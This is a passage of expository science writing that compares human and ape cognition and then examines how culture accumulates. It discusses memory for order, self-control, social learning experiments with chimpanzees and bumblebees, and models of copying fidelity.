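Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, appeared to find that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had a better memory than university students. A touchscreen showed five numerals, then covered them with white squares, which participants had to touch in the order of the numerals underneath. Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, whether the numerals had been visible for 0.65 seconds or 0.21. The students did as well as Ayumu at 0.65 seconds but fell to about 40 per cent at 0.21.

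Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice, both matched him at the shortest exposure. With six numerals, people did somewhat better than chimpanzees (see the previous section). Some of the chimpanzees' errors may not be memory failures, because in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* they also did worse with more numerals when the numerals stayed in view. Humans and chimpanzees therefore differ little in how many positions they can hold in memory. This finding is fairly secure, although it rests on a few highly trained chimpanzees.

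Humans have a much larger lead in how long they can remember something arbitrary. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023), two bonobos saw a blue or yellow square and had to pick the same colour after up to ten seconds. Their accuracy fell rapidly as the delay grew, whereas people can do such tasks without error after 48 hours. Part of this difference may come from language, because people can say "blue" to themselves. Animals can also remember things that matter to them for much longer. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) describes experiments in which scrub-jays remembered what food they had stored, where and when.

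### The order of events

Human adults easily tell "red then green" from "green then red", but other animals find it very difficult. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one, pigeons had to respond to a light A followed by a light B, but not to AA, BA or BB. They needed 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85 per cent correct. On the same test, people passed 95 per cent within 25 trials of each.

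Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that animals store no record of the order of stimuli. In their model, each stimulus leaves a trace whose strength rises towards 1 while the stimulus is present and falls towards 0 afterwards. An animal can therefore tell two sequences apart only to the extent that they leave different traces.

For example, suppose each light lasts one second. A second of exposure raises a trace halfway from its current strength to 1, and a second without the light reduces it to a fifth of its strength.

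| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 |

The last column gives the straight-line distance between the two pairs of traces. Under this model, an animal should confuse AB with BB most often and with AA least often, and experiments find the same ranking of difficulty. An animal that accurately remembered the order of stimuli would find all three comparisons easy. When the model was fitted to 68 sets of results, its predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

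The collection contained no great apes, so Lind and colleagues gave the test to four bonobos, using a blue screen and a yellow one. The bonobos had not learned it after more than 2,000 trials each, while five students learned it almost immediately. A further experiment, designed to check whether the bonobos' errors followed the trace model, was inconclusive because it found no differences between the sequences.

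Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that animals fail sequence tests because the sequences mean nothing to them. In their version, an experimenter dropped a ball of paper and a piece of food into a tube. If the paper went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell through into a box. Only one chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart, after 324 trials, and the monkeys did not get beyond training. Children found a version without the visible causal link difficult until they were 10 or 11.

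In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply that the apes and monkeys again struggled to tell the sequences apart, and that an animal with only fading memory traces could eventually do so. The second point is right, because AB and BA leave different traces. It also applies to the bonobo in the previous section that seemed to understand word order, because the last word of a request would leave the strongest trace.

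The children's results are the greater problem for the claim. According to *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, seven-month-old infants can recognise a pattern in the order of syllables and apply it to new syllables. Nine-year-olds use word order whenever they speak. If they fail a test of order, the test must demand something besides memory for order, such as realising that order matters. Apes could fail for the same reason. The gap in performance is large and well established, but the evidence that apes cannot store order at all is weak.

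### Self-control

Self-control here means holding back an immediate response in favour of a better one. In the 2007 comparison, the children were better at this than the chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees were better than the orangutans. Apes and children with more self-control did better on the physical tasks, but not on the social ones.

Herrmann, Misch and colleagues (2015), in *Uniquely human self-control begins at school age*, compared chimpanzees with three- and six-year-old children on a wider set of tasks. The participants had to resist an immediate reward, stop repeating an action that used to work, ignore a distracting noise and keep going after repeated failure. The three-year-olds performed much like the chimpanzees, and the six-year-olds controlled their impulses better than both groups.

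The results also depend on the reward. Rosati and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, offered chimpanzees and adult humans a little food at once or more food after two minutes, and the chimpanzees waited more often. People were more patient when the reward was money. The gap in self-control is therefore one of degree, and is small or absent in early childhood. The advantage of six-year-olds is fairly secure, but adults have also spent years telling them to wait, and many have started school.

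### Relational reasoning

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that humans differ in kind from other animals in how they reason about relations. They think other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans can reason about relations between relations, as in the previous section's example of the doghouse and the birdhouse.

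Trained chimpanzees pass matching tests that seem to require this, for example by matching one pair of identical shapes with another. Penn and colleagues reply that the animals may only be matching the amount of variety in each display. Pigeons and baboons can sort displays of 16 matching or 16 different pictures, but do worse when the displays contain fewer pictures. Measured in bits, the variety is 4 (log₂ 16) for 16 different pictures, 1 for two different pictures, and 0 for identical pictures. The contrast is therefore weaker with fewer pictures. An animal that understood "same" and "different" should do as well with few pictures as with many.

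But young children also find relational matching hard. Reindl and colleagues describe experiments in which four-year-olds passed only after practice on a simpler matching task, or did better when the problem was part of a story. Failure may therefore come from attending to the wrong thing.

Christie, Gentner and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Sensitivity to Relational Similarity and Object Similarity in Apes and Children*. Apes and three-year-olds could find a reward in a second set of containers by looking in the same relative position as in the first. Chimpanzees and bonobos did this without training, though less reliably than the children. When the second set included a tempting match to an individual object in the first, it distracted the children more than the apes, so attention to objects doesn't explain why apes lag behind. The study supports a difference of degree between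 apes and humans in understanding spatial relations, but the more abstract relations that Penn and colleagues have in mind remain in dispute.

### What others believe

In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) concludes from 25 years of research that great apes understand others' goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge. A stricter test is whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs. From about the age of four, children can usually say where a mistaken person will look for a hidden object, so the two-and-a-half-year-olds in the 2007 study would probably have failed such a test too.

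In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked apes' eyes while the apes watched films. In the films, a man saw an object hidden in one of two places, and someone removed it while he was away. When he came back, the apes tended to look first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find it.

Kano and colleagues (2019) tested whether the apes were following a simple rule, that people return to where they last saw something. In their film, the man was behind a barrier during the removal. Some apes had learned by using the barrier themselves that it was see-through, and others that it was opaque. All the apes then saw the same film, but only those who had learned that the barrier was opaque expected the man to be mistaken. This result is hard to explain unless the apes used their own experience to work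 out what he could see.

These results make it unlikely that apes lack the ability entirely. But looking at the right place is easier than choosing or explaining it, and apes have mostly failed tests that require a choice. Several laboratories have also failed to repeat similar eye-tracking results with human toddlers. Humans and apes probably differ in degree, but the evidence is not yet secure.

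### Vocal imitation

Human children learn thousands of words by listening. The chimpanzee Viki, whom two psychologists raised at home and trained to speak, managed about four, including "mama" and "cup", and pronounced them poorly. Other apes do have some control over their voices. *Vocal fold control beyond the species-specific repertoire in an orang-utan* (Lameira and colleagues, 2016) describes an imitation game in which an orangutan named Rocky raised or lowered the pitch of a call to match a human's. The call differed from those in a large collection of orangutan recordings.

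The main limit on speech in other primates appears to be in the brain. Fitch and colleagues (2016) used X-ray films of macaques to model the sounds their throats and mouths could make, and found a range wide enough for intelligible speech. Humans have direct connections from the motor cortex to the nerve cells that control the larynx, and these are absent or much weaker in other primates.

Rocky's calls mean that the gap in vocal imitation isn't absolute, but it is closer to a difference in kind than any other gap described here, and it is the best established. Parrots, many songbirds, dolphins and seals can also imitate sounds. Vocal imitation isn't necessary for language, since deaf people who sign have complete languages.

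### Whether one number could reproduce these differences

| Ability | Gap between humans and other apes | How secure |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and space | Absent at two, clear by four | Fairly secure |
| Copying and communication | Degree, already large at two | Lead fairly secure, size uncertain |
| Number of positions held in memory | Small difference of degree | Fairly secure, from few chimpanzees |
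| Memory for order | Very large, possibly of kind | Performance secure, cause disputed |
| Self-control | Small or absent at three, degree by six | Fairly secure |
| Relational reasoning | At least degree | Difference of kind disputed |
| Understanding false beliefs | Probably degree | Weak |
| Vocal imitation | Nearly of kind | Secure |

Adult humans could rank above other apes on a single score, because the table lists no ability in which other apes clearly outperform people with equal practice. In Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, the psychologist David Premack says that each of an animal's abilities is tied to one goal, while humans can apply theirs to many, which is a reason to think that the human advantage is general.

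A single number for intelligence also fails to rank other species. Chimpanzees do better than dogs on physical tasks but worse on social ones. Parrots are far better than chimpanzees at vocal imitation, but few people would infer that parrots are more intelligent in general. A scale that separates monkeys from pigeons would not predict the findings on memory for order. Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant differences between species in how quickly they learned sequences, although the species included both monkeys and pigeons.

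A single increase in information capacity could still produce gaps of very different sizes between humans and other apes, if apes fall further behind on the tasks that need more capacity. But chimpanzees can hold five positions in memory, while bonobos fail to learn the order of two colours. Unless the bonobos misunderstood the task, the theory of information capacity wrongly predicts that remembering five positions is harder for apes than learning the order of two colours.

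Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait unique to humans explains human cognition. They describe humans as flexible all-rounders whose abilities strengthen one another. In one of their examples, a reward may fall from either of a tube's two exits. Children learn to hold a hand under each exit at age three or four, while apes do not. Yet children asked to make a hook from wire on their own do no better than other flexible tool-users until they are eight or nine, and a crow has solved the same problem. Toddlers can learn to use a new tool within minutes by watching someone else, years before they can invent one as simple as a hook.

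## How culture adds to individual intelligence

Toddlers can copy a tool years before they can invent one, because they can learn from other people. Two accounts of human success disagree about how much of human ability is acquired this way. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker attributes human success mainly to reasoning, which language and cooperation make more powerful. Boyd and colleagues argued in 2011 that people survive by using tools and practices that they could not have invented and often do not understand.

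### The cognitive niche

Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved not to be eaten. Prey have speed or armour, plants have poisons, and the animals that eat them have evolved ways round these defences. Both sides change over many generations, but people can devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, and the other species can respond only by evolving. Following the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, Pinker calls this way of living the cognitive niche.

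Pinker's example is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn the crust of old termite nests at one entrance because it gives off heavy smoke, block the other entrances when smoke comes out of them, and listen at the ground for the animal. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was and dig there. Pinker accepts that the hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

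Pinker describes three adaptations rather than a single scale of intelligence: technical know-how, cooperation with people who are not relatives, and grammatical language. Each makes the other two more valuable. For example, someone who teaches another person to fish can still fish, so knowledge is easier to trade for favours than the fish itself. This encourages cooperation, which in turn gives people a reason to share what they know. Pinker treats culture as a product of the three adaptations and sees no need to make cultural evolution a major separate cause.

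### Surviving on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues argue that intelligence alone is not enough for people to survive. As an example, they ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November, and they describe how the Central Inuit survived there.

1. *Clothing.* The average temperature in the winter months is between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit made their best clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They stretched, scraped and moistened the skins until they were soft, and wore five layers on their feet. They sewed with sinew, using needles that made holes narrower than the thread.
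2. *Shelter.* On the sea ice they built domed snow houses about 3 metres high, with a long entrance tunnel to keep the heat in. Skins hung inside the walls let the room reach 10 to 20 °C while the snow stayed near freezing.
3. *Heat and light.* There are no trees, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them, with moss as a wick.
4. *Seals.* A seal keeps several breathing holes open in the ice. The hunter smelled a hole to check that it was in use, felt its shape with a curved piece of antler, and laid a bit of down over the opening. He waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, and then struck with a harpoon whose head came off on a line.
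5. *Caribou.* Hunters had to shoot caribou from a distance, but they had only driftwood, horn and antler for their bows. A short bow of such material breaks easily if it is thick enough to be powerful. They made bows that were thin, wide and curved forward, and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where the bow stretches when the archer draws it.

These techniques depend on one another. The lamp burns seal fat, and a seal hunter needs clothes warm enough to stand still in. The clothes are made from caribou skin, hunting caribou requires a bow, and the bow needs sinew, which the Inuit took from caribou. A newcomer who reinvented one of these things would gain little without the others.

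The British explorer John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The expedition had a large library, a picked crew and food for three years, but when the food ran short the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples, had lived there for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903–04, he learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had nearly 130 men to feed and Amundsen had six, but even a small party would have needed to know how to catch a seal.

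The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because the same population lost knowledge and later regained it. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older members of the group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered these things but could not make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make the tools. They adopted them at once, and their numbers grew.

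These cases are strong evidence that human intelligence isn't enough without inherited knowledge, but they leave open whether a less intelligent species could have managed with that knowledge. Franklin's men were intelligent but didn't have the knowledge. The opposite case would be an ape with an Inuit upbringing. If the ape failed, Pinker could still be right that intelligence explains why only our species has such knowledge to inherit.

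### Practices that work without being understood

The two accounts lead to different predictions about whether people understand the techniques they use. If reasoning produces techniques, at least some users should be able to explain why they work, but if techniques improve through copying and small changes, users may not know why.

Women in Fiji avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them and their babies from toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share these taboos but give different reasons for them. Reasoning can even do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes Joseph Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it edible, but a shorter process can remove the bitterness and still leave enough cyanide to cause serious harm over the years. A cook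 who reasonably concluded that the root was safe once it no longer tasted bitter would slowly poison the family.

Children seem prepared to learn from others. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps, children usually copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones.

To make a population better adapted, culture has to improve knowledge as well as spread it, for example by letting each generation start from its parents' bow instead of a bare stick. Defenders of the cognitive niche have argued that culture helps simply because copying takes less effort than working things out, but Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort would not be enough to make a population better adapted. While copiers are rare, most of the people they copy have tested their techniques for themselves. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, who haven't checked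 whether the techniques still work when conditions change. Copying keeps spreading until it brings no more benefit than learning alone, and the population is then no better off than it was without copying.

The history of the kayak keel offers some support to both sides. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a respected hunter in West Greenland, began looking for a way to fire a gun from a kayak, which veered off course when he put down his paddle. He tried trailing a line behind it, which did not work, and then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied the plate, made it badly, and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayak steady, and 50 years of small changes turned them into the modern keel. Reimer was reasoning about cause and effect, as Pinker would expect,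 but the version that worked was an accident, and it spread because others were copying him.

### The three-stage puzzle box

In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys to find out what other species lack. Pushing a door aside released a small reward. Pressing a button then let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly large stickers for the children.

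| | Participants | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4, in groups | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees, in groups | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins, one group | about 20 | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four more groups of chimpanzees, a trained female demonstrated all three stages, but this did not help the others much.

Dean and colleagues recorded 23 cases of teaching among the children, such as one telling another which button to push, and 215 cases of a child giving away a sticker. They saw neither in the animals. Children also copied one another's actions more than the animals did. Children who received more instruction got further (a correlation of 0.60), as did those who received more gifts (0.54) or copied more (0.41). All 15 children who reached the last stage had benefited from at least one of these, and the 11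 who had benefited from none did not reach it. Dean and colleagues found no support for four other explanations: that animals steal from those who succeed, that dominant animals keep others away, that animals ignore low-ranking inventors, and that animals stop exploring once they have found one solution.

The study did not test children working alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) did, giving 35 children of about the same age up to 20 minutes each with the box. Without help, 9 reached the last stage, compared with 15 of the children in groups, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer at the first stage, which 19 of the lone children never opened, compared with 8 of those in groups, so being in a group may mainly have encouraged children to try.

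Reindl and colleagues note that the box still tests cumulative culture under a minimal definition like Mesoudi and Thornton's. But it does not if cumulative culture must produce something that no individual could invent alone, because a four-year-old can solve the box alone.

About a quarter of the children who worked alone solved in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees solved in 30 hours. Teaching and copying cannot explain that difference, but better reasoning might. However, the children had been told there were three kinds of sticker to win, and they had grown up with buttons and dials, so part of their skill at inventing came from culture before the test began.

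### Learning what nobody in the group had invented

Chimpanzee groups differ in their tools and habits, but some researchers doubt that the animals copy one another's techniques. They propose that each chimpanzee reinvents the technique and learns from watching others only where to look. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* provides some evidence for this. Captive chimpanzees with no demonstrator eventually discovered all but two of the methods for getting at a piece of bait. If apes can learn only what they could have invented alone, their culture can never exceed what individuals can do.

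Two studies published in March 2024 tested this limit. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) installed a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting in the ball, and push it shut. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. They were interested, since each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts.

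The researchers then trained one female in each group and gave the groups 39 two-hour sessions with her. Fourteen others learned the skill, in an order that followed who had watched whom. One learned after seeing nine successes, while another saw 406 and never learned.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, but no bee opened one. Training a demonstrator took about two days and required a temporary reward under the blue tab, because bees would not push it without one. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside demonstrators for up to 13 hours, and five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded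 for the first step.

All five successful bees had learned from demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately succeeded. A bee following close behind a squeezing partner ends up making the same movement, so it could learn to link that movement with the sugar without understanding or imitating anything. This kind of social learning evidently doesn't need a large brain, since a bee has only about a million neurons.

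It's less certain that the animals could not have invented these solutions. Suppose that a chimpanzee has a 1 per cent chance of solving the machine in any three months. The chance that 66 chimpanzees all fail is then 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52 per cent, so their failure in Zambia would not be surprising. Yet over 40 years the same chimpanzee would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰). The bees are stronger evidence, because most forage for no more than a few weeks, though Bridges and colleagues allow that one bee in a million might invent the solution.

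In both studies, the experimenters also supplied the solution that the chimpanzees or bees learned, whereas cumulative culture requires a population to produce its own improvements and build on them. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen says that people are far more inclined than chimpanzees to learn from others, and that the main causes of the difference between human and chimpanzee culture may lie elsewhere altogether.

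### Open-ended culture

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from evidence of this kind that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?*, one of Morgan's examples is leafcutter ants, whose young queens have carried fungus from their mother's nest to their own for millions of years. The fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. Another is humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex. But these changes eventually stop, as do those passed on through epigenetic inheritance, in which chemical marks alter how genes work without altering the genes, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition shapes its young. Human culture seems able to keep changing without limit.

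Morgan and Feldman weigh seven further features that might set human culture apart:

- People pass on what they acquire during their lives.
- They inherit from many individuals and not only from parents.
- They produce new variants on purpose, whereas mutations are random.
- The range of things they can pass on is very wide.
- Culture affects how well individuals survive and reproduce.
- It affects how well their genes spread.
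- It changes the course of evolution.

They settle on the fourth, the range of what can be passed on, and argue that this range is open-ended in humans. The experiments above give reasons to doubt the first three. The trained chimpanzees passed on an acquired skill, the bees learned from other workers rather than a parent, and an ape trying to get at peanuts is not varying its behaviour at random. The last three describe consequences of culture, so they would not explain why those consequences are so much larger in humans.

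Calling culture "open-ended" is close to just describing take-off, since both mean that culture doesn't level off. To explain take-off, we need to know what makes open-ended culture possible. Morgan suggests that it is people's ability to plan with subgoals. Morgan's example is cooking breakfast, where getting out the pots, combining the ingredients, cooking and serving are each a step in the plan, with smaller steps of its own.

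Suppose an animal has ten basic actions and can plan three steps at a time. It can form 10³, or 1,000, procedures, and its culture has to stop growing once it has found the useful ones. If it can also treat a whole procedure as a single step, it can combine the 1,000 procedures in threes to form a billion more, and then combine those, while still handling only three things at a time. A small change in how a mind organises actions could therefore remove this limit on cultural growth without any increase in memory.

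The idea still needs a direct test. Fourteen chimpanzees learned to fetch a ball in order to use it in a drawer, which looks like pursuing a subgoal, though perhaps they learned it as a fixed chain of movements. If apes can manage one level of nested subgoals, the idea has to be that they cannot manage several, which would be a difference of degree with a very large effect.

### Number words and rising IQ scores

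Minds produce culture and pass it on, but culture also changes how well minds perform. According to Pinker, people in most times and places have had exact ideas of only "one", "two" and "many", and a rough sense of larger amounts. Counting has to be learned. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank and colleagues (2008) asked them to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread. They did this well while they could see the spools lined up, but made mistakes with larger numbers when the spools were hidden. English speakers make similar mistakes when having to repeat speech aloud keeps them from counting. People do not seem to need number words to grasp that two sets match, but the words let them remember the number exactly.

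IQ scores have changed much more. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so test publishers have to test a new sample from time to time. In *The mean IQ of Americans*, James Flynn (1984) collected studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They generally scored higher on the older one, which meant that the earlier sample had done worse. The average rose by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978. An average American of 1932 would have scored about 86 by 1978 standards, below roughly four-fifths of the population. Researchers have since found rises in many other countries.

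Genes cannot have changed that much in 46 years. In Norway, military conscripts' intelligence test scores rose for decades and then fell. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found both the rise and the fall among brothers with the same parents (*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*). Better nutrition and health may have contributed, but schooling certainly has. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimate that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points.

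The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning and much smaller in vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn argued that people had learned to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, not that they had become more intelligent in every sense. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A schoolchild now says that both are mammals, which is the correct answer on the test.

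If culture raises scores on intelligence tests, those scores are partly a product of the culture they are meant to explain. The hominins whose culture first began to grow rapidly had no schools and probably no number words, so they may have needed much less intelligence than tests of living people would suggest.

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes an approach that treats reading, writing and mathematics as skills people acquire because earlier generations built surroundings that make them learnable. On this view, a mind much like a living chimpanzee's or bonobo's needed only small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention to start relying more on social learning.

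### Whether only some minds can absorb a culture

Chimpanzees raised among people, as Viki was, do not become like people, which is an obvious objection to explaining human intelligence by culture alone. Pinker notes that only some humans invented the parts of modern knowledge, but all can learn them. If culture improves only minds that can absorb it, that ability comes first, and a defender of the single-axis model can call it intelligence.

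For example, children come to understand number words as a system, whereas Ai, the mother of the chimpanzee Ayumu, learned numerals as separate labels. She learned to match them with sets of up to nine objects, but needed long training for each new numeral. Children also start slowly, learning "one", "two" and "three" separately over many months. Then, usually at about three and a half or four, they grasp how counting works and apply it to every number word they know. Pinker suggests that they see an analogy between the order of the words and the growing size of the sets.

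This reply refutes the view that culture alone separates the species. It doesn't justify using test scores to measure inborn differences, because a score still depends on both the capacity and what the person has learned. It also doesn't show that the capacity lies on a single scale. A child who learns to count uses memory, attention to an adult, a readiness to recite words before knowing what they mean, and an ability to spot the analogy. An ape could fail because it lacks any one of these.

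### Measuring invention and social learning apart

If absorbing culture and inventing things are separate abilities, it should be possible to measure one without the other. Researchers usually give the same task to two groups, one with a demonstrator and one without. The performance of the group without a demonstrator measures invention, and the other group's improvement over that measures social learning.

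| | Succeeded without a demonstrator | Succeeded with others to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Children, three-stage box | 9 of 35 (26%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Chimpanzees, ball and drawer | 0 of 66 | 14 of 64 (22%) |
| Bumblebees, two tabs | None in three colonies | 5 of 15 (33%) |

Bumblebees improved the most, by 33 percentage points, and children the least, by 17, but these figures don't show which species is better at social learning. The tasks and times were different, and a box that many children can open alone leaves less room for improvement. A fair comparison would need several boxes of graded difficulty, so that researchers could compare species on boxes that are equally hard for each to open alone.

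Even then, social and individual learning would be hard to separate. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that learning is rarely purely one or the other. Someone who has watched a bow being made still has to practise, and someone inventing a new bow starts from bows they have seen. The chimpanzee that saw 406 successes may have failed to copy, or it may have grasped the idea but failed at the individual practice needed afterwards. Both kinds of learning also use memory and attention, so an improvement in either could raise both scores.

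Still, Herrmann's comparison of children with apes and the records of innovation in birds suggest that invention and social learning are partly separate abilities, so a species could be good enough at one and not at the other. The experiments with trained demonstrators suggest that chimpanzees may lack a steady supply of improvements worth copying as much as they lack the ability to copy them.

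## How cultural accumulation can have a threshold

Copying well gains an animal little unless others already know something worth copying, and such knowledge builds up only if animals copy well. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, worked out when a species can start accumulating culture despite this circularity. Researchers have since used models to look for thresholds in how accurately learners copy, how many of them learn from one another, and how brain growth and cultural growth reinforce each other.

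### When accurate copying cannot spread

Boyd and Richerson imagine animals that can learn a useful skill. In each generation, the environment has a small chance of changing and making the old skill useless. Individual learners try to work the skill out alone. Copiers watch a member of the previous generation and pick up the skill if that animal has it. Otherwise, they also try to work it out alone. Copying needs extra brain machinery, which reduces fitness even in an animal that learns nothing.

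If both ways of learning take equal effort, a copier does better than an individual learner when

> *s* × (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *δ*) × *D* > *K*.

Here *s* is the chance that the watched animal has the skill, *γ* the chance that the environment has changed, *δ* the chance of learning the skill alone, *D* the skill's value and *K* the fitness lost by having the machinery for copying. Copying helps only an animal that sees the skill, can still use it and would not have learned it alone.

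Suppose *δ* is 5 per cent and *γ* is 1 per cent. While copiers are rare, almost everyone they watch is an individual learner, so *s* is also 5 per cent. Copying is then a net advantage only if the machinery for it reduces fitness by less than 4.7 per cent of what the skill adds. In a population of copiers, the skill persists until the environment changes. On average 84 per cent of the animals have it, and copying is a net advantage as long as the reduction is less than 79 per cent of what the skill adds. If the reduction is 20 per cent, a population of copiers would keep the ability to copy, but the first few copiers would leave fewer offspring than their neighbours. By the same formula, copying would become a net advantage only once about 81 per cent of the population could copy.

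Boyd and Richerson call this obstacle an "adaptive valley". The valley remains in their second model, which allows a behaviour to improve over many generations. If each learner closes 5 per cent of the gap between its starting point and the best possible behaviour, a line of perfect copiers closes 90 per cent of the gap in 45 generations. But the first copier lives among animals that all started from scratch, so it can copy only the first 5 per cent.

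Simpler social learning avoids the valley. A young monkey that follows its mother to good feeding places finds them faster than it would alone, and it benefits even if no other monkey does the same. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also suggests that the conditions for accurate copying may be harder to meet than those for simpler social learning, which would explain why social learning is common and cumulative culture is rare.

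A species could still cross the valley if the ability to copy came as a side effect of something else. Boyd and Richerson suggest theory of mind, which may have evolved because it helped animals predict one another's behaviour. The chimpanzees in the ball-and-drawer experiment fit this suggestion, since they could not use their ability to copy until somebody trained a demonstrator. But the bumblebees' success suggests that some learning of this kind needs little cognitive machinery, in which case the valley may be shallow for simple techniques.

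### Accuracy and the life of a technique

Even a population of copiers loses techniques. If a technique survives each generation with probability *p*, it lasts an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + ... = 1/(1 − *p*) generations. That is 10 generations if *p* is 0.90 and 100 if it is 0.99, so reducing the risk of loss from 10 per cent to 1 per cent gives people ten times as long to improve the technique.

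Complex techniques are harder to keep because a learner has to get every step right. The table below is for a 20-step technique and assumes that mistakes are independent and that the technique survives if at least one learner in each generation copies all of it.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of copying all 20 steps | Average life with one learner per generation | Average life with ten learners |
|---|---|---|---|
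| 0.90 | 12% | 1.1 generations | 3.7 generations |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1.6 generations | 85 generations |
| 0.99 | 82% | 5.5 generations | 25 million generations |

In practice, many learners fail at the same awkward step, so their mistakes are less independent than assumed here and the figures in the last column are exaggerated. But the figures still show how a modest improvement in accuracy can turn a passing habit into a permanent tradition, and how extra learners can make up for poor copying.

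These figures rise steeply without any sharp threshold. A threshold appears once people also create new techniques, as in Lewis and Laland's (2012) simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. A group starts with two of ten possible basic ideas. At each of 5,000 steps, it does exactly one of four things: invents another basic idea, combines two techniques, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful techniques are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland use the rate of loss to represent fidelity, since groups that copy accurately lose fewer techniques.

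Cumulative culture developed only when the probability of loss was 0.5 or less, and the number and complexity of techniques jumped when that probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The rate of loss accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in how rich the cultures became, the rate of combination for 30 per cent and the rate of modification for 10 per cent. The rate of inventing basic ideas had no significant effect. The percentages overlap because the four rates depend on one another.

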